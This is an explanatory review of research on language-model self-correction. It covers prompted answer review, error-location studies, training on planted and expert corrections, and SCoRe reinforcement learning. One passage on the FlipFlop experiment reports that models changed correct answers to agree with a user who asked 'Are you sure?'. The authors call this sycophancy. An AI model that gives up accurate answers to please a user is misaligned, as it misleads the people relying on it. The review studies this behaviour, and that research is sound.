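The evaluation runs included skilful performances by models that had already practised, as well as mistakes and recoveries. All of these runs were removed together, so performance may have dropped because the training data had fewer examples of recovery or because it had fewer examples of the task done quickly and well. Removing only the runs that contain a recovery, and then measuring how the robot responds to a failed grasp, would separate the two explanations.

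## Pretrained language models asked to find and fix their own mistakes

Web text is by far the largest set of demonstrations anyone has used to train a model. If scale alone teaches recovery, language models trained on it should be able to correct their own mistakes. Researchers can test this easily by asking a model a question and then asking it to check its answer.

In experiments from 2023, asking models to check their own answers usually made the answers worse. Later experiments suggest that models can continue a correction fairly well once someone has started it for them, but seldom start one themselves. Almost all the models tested were chat models, which developers had trained further on chosen answers and often on human ratings. Most of the results therefore reflect both pretraining on web text and this later training.

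### Answer, review, answer again

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used what is now the standard test. The model answers a question. A second prompt tells it to review its answer for problems, and a third asks it to answer again using the review. Nobody tells the model whether its first answer was right, so any improvement is intrinsic self-correction.

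The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | After one review | After two | CommonSenseQA, first answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
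| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every model was less accurate at the end than at the start on both benchmarks. Some of the drops are small, and all models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per benchmark, so for the others one percentage point is two questions. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) later tested the method with GPT-3.5 on five other tasks. Accuracy fell on all five, including a drop from 46.4% to 24.3% on base-9 addition.

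Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the true answers to end the reviewing once the model was right. This prevented the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy could not fall. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% this way. Random guessing would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so a model that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would fix half its errors within two rounds and reach about 88%.

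Some other gains came from poor first prompts. In one earlier experiment, models had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that every concept had to appear. Self-correction raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

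Reviewing also takes computation that a model could use in other ways. In one method, three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

### Were the prompts fair?

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, object that an instruction to "find problems" implies that there are problems. They still tested models on their own errors, but with neutral prompts that ask the model to verify its answer and with the temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, set to zero.

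With these prompts, average accuracy across the benchmarks rose by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points for all four main models. With the prompts from Huang and colleagues, it fell for three of the four, and GPT-4-Turbo lost 8.6 points. Much of the drop in accuracy is therefore due to the wording of the prompt.

The gains are tiny, however. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, or about one more right answer in 1,221 questions. When GPT-3.5 instead gave its first answer without reasoning, reviewing that answer raised its accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%, the same score it got by reasoning before its first answer. The review may simply have given the model another chance to reason, and Liu and colleagues liken self-correction to prompting a model to reason step by step.

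Temperature matters less than the prompt's wording. Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, and both got worse after reviewing their answers. When they used a fairly neutral prompt that asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy was half a point lower on each benchmark after two rounds. Despite their opposing titles, the two papers report similar results for GPT-4-Turbo, whose accuracy changes very little when it reviews its answers under neutral wording.

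Liu and colleagues found one larger gain in a side experiment, where the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 improved from 73.7% to 85.4% on average over three benchmarks. But its first answers were worse than those of the 3-billion-parameter version, which scored 80.6%, so something other than weak reasoning, such as the way it presented its answers, may have lowered its first score.

### Changing an answer is not correcting it

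Reviewing raises accuracy only if the model fixes more answers than it spoils, and this gets harder as the first answers improve. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, with about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so to break even it had to be about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A model whose accuracy falls may therefore still have some ability to recognise its mistakes, but too little to be useful.

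In the FlipFlop experiment (*Are You Sure?*, 2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues asked ten models questions with a fixed set of possible answers, then challenged each reply with a line such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average.

Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes were not random. GPT-4 changed about 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, but about 88% of its first answers were right. Based on these averages, changing right answers lowered its accuracy by about 9 points, while changing wrong ones could raise it by at most 3.5.

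The wording mattered here too. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. Neither challenge contains any information about the question. Laban and colleagues call the result sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. They also cite research showing that people taking multiple-choice tests usually gain marks by changing answers after reflection. The models changed answers too, but lacked the judgement needed to improve their scores by doing so.

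### Finding the error is often the harder part

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. Models generally struggled to find logical mistakes in reasoning that a language model had written, even when the mistakes were clear-cut. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was and had them backtrack from there, performance improved on all five reasoning tasks.

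The error's location counts as outside feedback because it reveals that a mistake exists, so these repairs are not intrinsic self-correction. But they do suggest that models often fail to correct errors because they don't notice them, not because they can't fix them. The difficulty extends to other people's work. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models good at solving maths problems struggle to locate the first error in a student's solution, even with a correct solution to consult.

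Models may detect their own mistakes more easily in simple factual claims. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 identified most of the false claims it had made. A model can check a single claim against what it learned in training, but to find a flaw in a long argument it has to follow each step.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model's ability to correct a mistake depends on who appears to have made it. He put the same wrong answer or flawed working either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. The text was identical except for the markers that show who is speaking. He planted the error in both cases, so the model had not produced even the one in its own reply.

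The table gives the average share of questions that 14 open models, none of them reasoning models, went on to answer correctly.

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths with an inserted mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths with mistakes made by language models | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

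Tsui calls the gap between the first two columns the self-correction blind spot. To measure it, he divides a model's accuracy on errors in its reply by its accuracy on errors in the user's message, then subtracts the result from one. A score of 0% means the model did equally well on both, and 100% means it corrected only the user's errors. The average was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model that he tested separately, scored 41.4%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.

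These models correct other people's errors well, even though they are poor at locating them. Tsui scored the final answer, so a model given a user's flawed solution can succeed by ignoring it and solving the problem from scratch. When the flawed working begins the model's own reply, the model has to stop and start again. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a failure to restart rather than a failure to recognize the error.

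The benchmark shows only that "Wait" helps when there is an error to fix, because every question comes with one. Adding the word only after errors resembles the use of true answers in the experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised. In ordinary use, "Wait" would also follow right answers, and the benchmark can't measure how many of those it would turn into wrong ones.

Results were much less encouraging for mistakes that models had really made. Tsui collected errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then showed each error to the same model as if the user had made it. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. The models may not have known how to solve most of these problems, whereas planted errors are often in problems that a model can solve easily. Tsui accepts that the 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models miss their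 own errors in practice. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference between inserted and natural mistakes in their small models.

### Why "Wait" might work

Tsui traces the blind spot to supervised fine-tuning data. He counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "However". In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained none. In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Further training on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced one model's blind spot by about three-quarters.

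He also measured the average difference in two models' internal activity between text in the user's message and text in the model's own reply. He then shifted each model's activity towards the user-message condition while it processed an error in its own reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of school maths problems answered correctly from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the error was actually in the user's message.

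The word "Wait" barely moved the model's activity in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way. Tsui suspects that it relies on pretraining, because text after such a word often re-examines what came before. If so, these models learned from web text how to continue a correction but gained little tendency to begin one. This could be because writers usually delete their mistakes instead of correcting them on the page.

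The evidence for this explanation is indirect. All 14 models had further training after pretraining, which for the Qwen3 models included reinforcement learning on reasoning. Their response to "Wait" may come from that later training. Testing the same models straight after pretraining would show whether fine-tuning suppressed self-correction or the models never learned it from web text.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, instead attributes the blind spot to disturbances that do not die away as the model writes. It summarises their growth in a number, ρ, and claims the blind spot appears exactly when ρ is at least 1. It reports ρ values of 1.08 to 1.42 for text models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which had large blind spots, and 0.74 to 0.91 for models trained by reinforcement learning, which had small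 ones.

The proof assumes that a model's own error is a disturbance in its internal state, while someone else's error is ordinary text in the prompt. In Tsui's experiment, the experimenter supplied both kinds of error as ordinary text, so the assumed difference is absent from the result the theory is meant to explain.

Its explanation of "Wait" has another problem. The paper gives a formula for how strongly a word must disturb the model to trigger a correction, and illustrates it with ρ = 0.95. But the paper's own theory predicts no blind spot at that value, and the paper itself describes the formula as "vacuous" where there is a blind spot. The reported link between ρ and the blind spot could still be real, but the theory does not explain it.

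### Models that have only read

The most direct evidence about web text comes from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, a 2025 study by the company Essential AI. It tested 40 checkpoints (saved copies) of the OLMo-2 models from different stages of pretraining, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The study gave each checkpoint questions along with reasoning that led to a wrong answer, usually followed by "Wait,".

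In one set of tests, models had to correct faulty reasoning written by other models. Every checkpoint corrected at least one error in five of the six question sets, and 31 of the 40 checkpoints did so in the sixth, where the task was to work out a program's input. The models corrected more errors as pretraining went on, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of training compute. One early checkpoint wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and gave a new answer. On a set of school maths questions, accuracy also rose with pretraining when the researchers left out the word "Wait,".

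Better maths skills could explain some of this improvement, because the study counts any right answer after faulty reasoning as reflection, even if the model never mentions a mistake. But explicit remarks about mistakes also became clearly more common with more pretraining in five of the six sets, and they accompanied most of the additional right answers in the school maths set.

The results for the models' own errors are weaker. For each model size, the researchers collected questions that every checkpoint had got wrong, then showed each checkpoint its own faulty reasoning followed by "Wait,". The paper reports some ability to self-correct in "about 64.2% of task attempts", which means that in 154 of 240 pairings of a checkpoint with a question set, the checkpoint fixed at least one error. The sets contained between 41 and 988 questions, so a checkpoint could count as self-correcting after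 fixing well under 1% of its errors.

Every first answer in this test was wrong, so accuracy could only rise, and some second attempts will have succeeded by luck. But the test was also unusually hard, because it used only questions that no checkpoint of that size had solved.

As pretraining went on, the models wrote more often that they had made a mistake. The correlation with training computation ranged from 0.49 to 0.88 across question sets. The correlation for successful correction was lower in every set, ranging from 0.09 to 0.69. Expressing doubt thus seems to develop more reliably than repairing the error. It is unclear whether the doubt reflects real detection, because the prompt had already supplied "Wait," and the test included no correct answers that a model could wrongly question.

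Pretraining can therefore produce some self-correction before any reinforcement learning. There is good evidence that pretrained models can correct planted errors when prompted to reconsider, but little evidence that they can correct their own. The evidence does not show that a pretrained model would stop partway through an answer without being prompted and fix a mistake it had just made.

### What later models changed

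The 2023 scores come from models that developers have since replaced. Huang and colleagues' conclusion no longer applies to the best systems, because current reasoning models routinely check and revise their work before they answer. In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90.8% of questions correctly after an error was planted in its reply, compared with 56.7% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

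These successes provide little evidence about what web text teaches, because most reasoning models have not only imitated human writing but also had reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on text written by other reasoning models. Even in 2023, the GPT models had been trained with human ratings as well as by imitation.

Even after that extra training, a model may not use what it has learned. Qwen3-14B uses the same network whether its "thinking" mode is on or off. It reached the right answer after 84.3% of planted errors with the mode on, and after 11.7% with it off. When Tsui left the mode off and added "Wait", the figure rose to 86.8%.

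## Supervised training on written-out mistakes and corrections

The most direct way to test whether demonstrations can teach a model to recover is to write mistakes and corrections into the training data. Models learn to correct the kinds of mistakes they train on. How well this carries over to their own mistakes varies between experiments, partly because a planted mistake can differ from a natural one even when they look identical. Data that starts from the model's own unfinished attempts has often worked better, though the gains are mostly small.

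### False starts in the pretraining data

In the 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on program-generated maths problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, and the solution calculates them one at a time. Most of the models' mistakes come from starting to calculate a quantity before they have the numbers it depends on.

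Suppose a problem says that each dance studio has 17 daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger bags, and the number of film studios is the sum of the two. A correct solution defines the daypacks, then the messenger bags, then the film studios. In the "retry" version, the solution might define the daypacks, start to define the film studios too early, stop and write a marker that means "go back", and then define the messenger bags instead.

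The researchers varied the retry rate, the chance of such a false start before each step. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more false starts in their data saw fewer problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the longest tests, in the version that states the question first.

| Retry rate | 23 operations (trained on up to 15) | 32 operations (trained on up to 21) |
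|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 78.3 | 85.3 |
| 5% | 78.8 | 86.3 |
| 10% | 81.7 | 90.4 |
| 20% | 88.3 | 92.1 |
| 40% | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| 50% | 94.5 | 93.7 |

The models rarely copied the errors. At a retry rate of 20%, a 20-step solution in the training data contains about five false starts on average, but the trained models made fewer than 0.3 per problem. A correct step was still the most likely continuation at each point, and the models mostly generated likely continuations. Masking the errors, which excludes them from the training objective, made little difference to accuracy. The "mode switch" in the 2023 part of the series, where flawed openings led to more mistakes, did not appear here. One likely reason is that every error in this data is followed immediately by its repair, so the data contains no examples of one error leading to another.

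Some of these gains may not come from recovery. A false start also shows the model which quantities it cannot yet compute, which could help it avoid errors in the first place.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the mistakes of a model trained only on correct solutions can be detected from its internal activity. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to predict whether the quantity just named could be computed yet. The probe was 99% accurate overall but detected only about 60% of the model's own mistakes. Having the model rewrite each sentence the probe flagged raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector helped much more, so the mistakes the probe missed mattered a great deal.

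The skill was hard to add after pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned the model trained on correct solutions on retry data with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of new ones. Across many settings at a retry rate of 20%, accuracy on the 23-operation problems ended up between 59% and 78%, no better than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning all the parameters raised it to 88.6%, about the same as pretraining on retry data, but took as many tokens as the original pretraining.

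Perfectly labelled errors are hard to obtain outside a synthetic task, so the researchers also tried a shortcut, using a later step from the same solution as the false start. Some of these "errors" are steps that would have been correct at that point. At a retry rate of 20%, the shortcut worked nearly as well as real errors. Average accuracy across all the tests was 95.1% with the shortcut, 96.2% with real errors and 91.8% with no errors. At a retry rate of 50%, the shortcut lowered the average to 74.6%, perhaps because the models learned to take back good steps.

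### Planted errors and natural ones

Wu and colleagues reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They fine-tuned three existing models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. For each model and task, they trained one copy on correct solutions only and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors.

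One example is 1234 × 5678. The solution multiplies 1234 by each digit of 5678 and then adds the results. The first addition is 9872 + 86380 = 96252, but the version with a planted error gives 106252, as though a digit had carried over. That version continues with "Ah! I made a mistake", repeats the addition correctly and reaches the final answer, 7006652. Masking kept the model from learning to produce the wrong sum, so it trained only on the acknowledgment of the mistake and the correction.

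The planted errors were realistic. The researchers based them on mistakes they had seen models make, then compared them with 100 flawed multiplication solutions from each model. For each solution, they generated 10,000 artificial errors at the point where the model had gone wrong. In 95% to 99% of cases, at least one exactly matched the model's own error.

The researchers tested recovery by cutting solutions off just after the first error and having the model continue. Some of the errors were planted. Others were natural errors made by the copy of the model trained only on correct solutions, so they were not, strictly speaking, the tested model's own.

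Performance was far worse on the natural errors. Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, where it was the strongest of the three models, it still recognised 78% of natural errors, but the share it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original error. Gemma 3's recognition of multiplication errors fell from 83% to 20%.

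### Why the two experiments disagree

The papers differ more in their conclusions than in the gains they measured. Training on planted errors raised the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' models by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication, and by about 10 points in Sudoku for two of the three models. In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) report a gain of 4 points as a success.

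That study also helps to test whether corrections must be numerous and come during pretraining. Raczkowska and colleagues further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model to turn plain-English questions into database queries. They used only 9,135 examples with written reasoning, and took the shortcut of inserting later steps as false starts. Accuracy was 54.7% after training on error-free reasoning and 58.7% with a retry rate of 20%. A model can therefore gain something from a small amount of retry data after ordinary pretraining, at least when training updates all its parameters.

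The best result with LoRA was 50.1%, which the researchers take as evidence that LoRA cannot teach self-correction. But they compared it with full training on error-free data rather than LoRA on error-free data, so LoRA may have been worse at learning the task itself. They also point out that the trained model was less confident just before it took back a step than just after. This is weak evidence that the model notices mistakes, since the false starts in the training data were chosen at random and so were hard to predict.

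The type of error probably matters more. In Ye and colleagues' problems, the model errs by attempting a step too early and recovers by attempting a different one. This mistake is also easier to detect, because after naming the wrong quantity, the model tries to compute it and lacks the numbers it needs. To correct a multiplication error, the model has to redo the same calculation it just got wrong.

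This also suggests why a planted error can be easier to correct than an identical natural one. If a model can add 9872 and 86380, a planted 106252 conflicts with the answer it would have given. But if the model produced 106252 itself, repeating the calculation will tend to give the same wrong answer. The coverage check showed that the planting procedure could produce the model's errors, but during training it planted them at random steps. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 solved 92% of the multiplication problems, so most planted errors must have replaced steps that it could do correctly.

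Sudoku fits this explanation less well. Wu and colleagues chose it because checking a move is much easier than finding one, yet recognition fell most steeply on it. However, they measured coverage only for multiplication, so the planted Sudoku errors may have resembled the natural ones less closely.

Models may also miss errors because of who appears to have made them. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, placed identical false claims in a model's own reasoning, a user's message, a tool's output or a memory block, across 12 combinations of model and subject. They attribute much of the failure to detect errors to these source labels, in line with Tsui's blind spot. Labels cannot explain the gap Wu and colleagues found, because both kinds of error appeared in the model's own working.

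Training can also teach a model to announce corrections without making it better at them. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers interfered with a model's internal activity to push its answers off topic. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on artificial responses that began off topic, admitted the error and then answered properly. With more of these examples in the training data, the model tried again more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed. The interference continued throughout each answer, which may have limited how good a second attempt could be.

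### Imitating a search

A related approach trains models to imitate a whole search, including its dead ends. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) adds solutions with a wrong step and a backtracking marker to a set of correct solutions. When the model later answers questions, a search procedure uses the marker to determine when to return to an earlier step.

Wu and colleagues consider this the closest earlier work to their own, but argue that it mostly teaches the model to carry out a standard search for Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. In such a search, the model reaches dead ends by deliberately trying options. Backing out of one requires a rule for what to try next, which is easier than noticing an unexpected mistake. Imitating a search also may not be the best use of training. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) studies the trade-off between training on search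 records and training on correct solutions alone in two structured games.

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that pretrained models could not backtrack meaningfully, and attributes this to the scarcity of backtracking in pretraining data. The researchers therefore used supervised fine-tuning to teach some backtracking before reinforcement learning. They generated many partial solutions to each problem and estimated which were likely to lead to a correct answer.

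The model easily learned examples that returned to a promising earlier point and finished from there, but had more difficulty with examples that joined an arbitrary wrong solution to a right one. This resembles the finding with the RaC robots that returning to a familiar position helps, although this result measures how well the model fitted the examples, not how often it recovered from errors.

### Expert corrections for coding agents

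If planted errors differ too much from natural ones, a developer can let the learner make its own mistakes and have an expert continue from there. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents that fix bugs in real software.

*Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* first measured covariate shift in two agents, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At each turn, it converted the history of each run into a list of numbers and measured how far the agents' histories were from Claude's. The gap dipped slightly over the first ten turns, grew sharply until about turn 30 and then kept growing. It was about the same for both agents. The measure picks up harmless differences in approach as well as mistakes.

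The researchers generated their corrections as follows:

1. The student model starts on a bug.
2. At a random point in the first 30 turns, the expert model takes over and works until the end. Nothing tells the expert that another model did the earlier work.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the repaired software passes its tests. They also discard runs with long stretches of repetition.
4. The student trains on the expert's turns but not on its own.

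In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. DAgger would instead have the expert supply a single action at each of the student's turns. As Lauffer explains, this is expensive with language models, and the software's tests cannot check a single action.

The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

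| Extra training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 expert corrections and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 expert corrections and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |

The model solved 20 more problems out of 500 when corrections replaced a third of the complete runs in its training data, with the total amount of data about the same. Luck could account for part of this gain, but Lauffer and colleagues also found an advantage for corrections with the 7-billion-parameter student. Mixing complete runs and corrections worked better than using either alone.

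The timing of the takeover had a small effect. Corrections that began in the first seven turns led to a score of 31.0%, while those that began after turn 15 led to 32.6%. One would expect a difference in this direction if later takeovers expose more of the student's mistakes, but it amounts to only eight problems.

Training on the student's turns as well as the expert's cut the score from 40.0% to 31.8%, wiping out nearly all the benefit. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on errors did not harm their models. Their errors were brief, random and immediately taken back, whereas a student's turns can contain long stretches of its usual bad habits. Keeping only successful runs did not solve the problem, because an agent can read the same file repeatedly and still fix an easy bug.

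It is less clear that the corrections taught the student to get unstuck. The researchers had GPT-5 sort the failed runs by cause, and their percentages imply that the original student got stuck in a loop on about 40 of the 500 problems. That number fell to about 28 after training on complete expert runs and about 29 after training on the best mixture. The corrections therefore increased the number of problems solved but did not reduce loops any more than complete expert runs did.

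A student's mistakes also change as it learns, so a fixed set of corrections goes out of date. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps and is trained on data collected in repeated rounds to address this problem. A teacher model scores the student's actions and takes over after errors. As the student stops making easy errors, new data concentrates on harder ones. The agent then goes through two stages of reinforcement learning, so its final performance does not show how much the corrections contributed.

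### Learning from failed attempts without an expert

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, had models supply their own corrections. The models had 7 billion and 14 billion parameters and had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Each model attempted 3,000 hard maths problems eight times. The researchers cut each failed attempt off halfway, had the same model continue it in five different ways, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. They then trained each model on those continuations but not on the failed first halves.

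On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% before training. It reached 34.7% after training on 6,000 ordinary correct solutions and 37.5% after training on 6,000 recoveries. The larger model's scores were 40.0%, 43.3% and 45.3%. For both models, the advantage of recoveries over ordinary solutions was less than the 3.3 points that each of the competition's 30 questions is worth, but it appeared on all seven benchmarks.

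The paper also argues that recoveries keep helping as the dataset grows, while correct solutions stop helping. When the researchers increased the number of correct solutions from 8,000 to 10,000, the smaller model's AIME score fell from 35.3% to 30.0%. But the score also fell, from 40.0% to 33.3%, when they made the same increase with recoveries from a single round of collection. It rose to 43.3% only when the 10,000 examples included a second round, which started from failed recovery attempts. This suggests that new kinds of failure matter more than additional examples of the same kind.

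This method gives limited evidence about recovery, for two reasons. Nobody checked that the first half of a failed attempt contained a mistake, so some "recoveries" may have had no error to correct. The model also wrote every continuation itself, so training could only increase how often it produced recoveries it was already capable of. It probably got that ability from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned through reinforcement learning.

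*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trained seven models on 8,416 stored pairs of continuations after a wrong step. In each pair, one continuation corrected the step and the other continued without correcting it, and the models learned to prefer the correction. Unlike plain imitation, this method also teaches the models what to avoid. The researchers chose it partly because the earlier SCoRe study had found that supervised training on corrections suffers from distribution shift.

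Average accuracy rose for all seven models, but most of the gains over a similar method without corrections were below 2 points. Gains were smaller for newer models, possibly because they already corrected themselves more often.

In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), the rate at which one model corrected wrong answers to science questions stayed at about 29% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The paper's method trains a model to answer without the record of earlier attempts that helped it during practice. This method raised the rate to about 51%, but it lowered the rate for a different model on programming problems.

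The clearest negative result comes from *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026). The researchers collected wrong solutions from Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol marked an error in each solution and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the model that could see this instruction and a full worked solution then continued from the error. The researchers kept the continuations that reached the right answer and made sense without the worked solution. In their standard training method, the student learns from the token-by-token predictions of a copy that can see the solution. They replaced a quarter, half or all of those updates with training on the continuations they had kept.

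The more corrections a model trained on, the better it predicted corrections on problems it had not seen. But when the models had to continue from an error themselves, all of those trained on corrections solved fewer problems than models trained by the standard method alone. Training only on corrections also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on five maths competitions by 7.25 points compared with no training.

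The test was small, with 25 held-out problems for one model and 20 for the other. The original models already solved 86% to 92% of them when starting from the original question or from the error, which left little room for improvement. The source of the corrections may also have hurt the results, because whoever writes a correction with the answer in view has information that the student will lack. This is the hidden confounder that Ortega and colleagues warned about.

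A separate test supports this explanation. When the copies could see the worked solution, they recovered from 75–89% of the errors, but they recognised at most 26% of flawed partial solutions as flawed. They could reach the right answer without finding the mistake, so their corrections may have taught the student little about how to find it.

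## Reinforcement learning on the model's own mistakes

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own mistakes, and it has produced the clearest gains in self-correction so far. The gains are smaller than the best-known figures suggest, and a good part of them comes from models learning not to change correct answers. They also seem to depend on the model already correcting itself sometimes before this training starts.

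### A second attempt at every problem

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on Gemini 1.5 Flash with 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style maths problems. After the model answered each problem, they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. They used the same instruction whether the first answer was right or wrong, so any improvement was intrinsic self-correction.

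In one problem, *n* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model has to find the remainder of (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6). After SCoRe training, the model correctly reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and gave the right remainder, 3.

The table compares SCoRe with the untrained model and with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. All figures are percentages of the 500 problems. "Fixed" problems went from wrong to right on the second attempt, and "spoiled" ones went from right to wrong.

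| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with unchanged right answers added | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with unchanged right answers added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

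The paper's headline figure is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Before training, the model's second attempts scored 11.2 points lower than its first. After training, they scored 4.4 points higher, which is 22 more problems solved out of 500.

Most of the 15.6-point gain came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where it did this fell by 14.4 points, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points, from 23 problems to 29. The trained model had fewer wrong answers to correct, though, and it corrected 14.5% of them, compared with just under 10% before training.

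The low starting point is also partly due to the prompt. With another prompting method, Self-Refine, the untrained model lost only 1.0 point on its second attempt. This fits the earlier finding that models abandon right answers when the prompt's wording implies they made a mistake.

SCoRe produced more actual repair in programming. After Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained on a separate set of programming problems, its second attempt raised accuracy on HumanEval from 52.4% to 64.6%. That is a gain of 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 points for the model without SCoRe training. The share of problems that the second attempt fixed nearly doubled with training, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

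### Why copying corrections fell short

Both supervised methods started from two-attempt records that the same Gemini model had produced. STaR kept only the records in which a right second attempt followed a wrong first one, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle three times. Pair-SFT made artificial corrections by pairing one of the model's wrong answers with a right one.

Kumar and colleagues traced the weak results to two failures. The first was distribution shift. The training data contained errors the model had made before training, but training changes the mistakes a model makes. To measure this, they tested the Pair-SFT model on stored first attempts by the original model and on its own current first attempts. As training went on, it corrected more of the stored errors, even on problems it had not trained on, but fewer of its own current ones.

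The programming results show the same failure. The Pair-SFT model repaired 59.8% of a stored set of faulty programs written by an older model, and the SCoRe model repaired 60.6%, compared with 47.3% before training. When the models revised their own HumanEval programs, the SCoRe model corrected a wrong program on 15.2% of the problems and broke a correct one on 3.0%, while the figures for the Pair-SFT model were 4.3% and 6.1%. Testing only on the stored errors would have made the two models look about equally good at correction. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between planted and natural errors.

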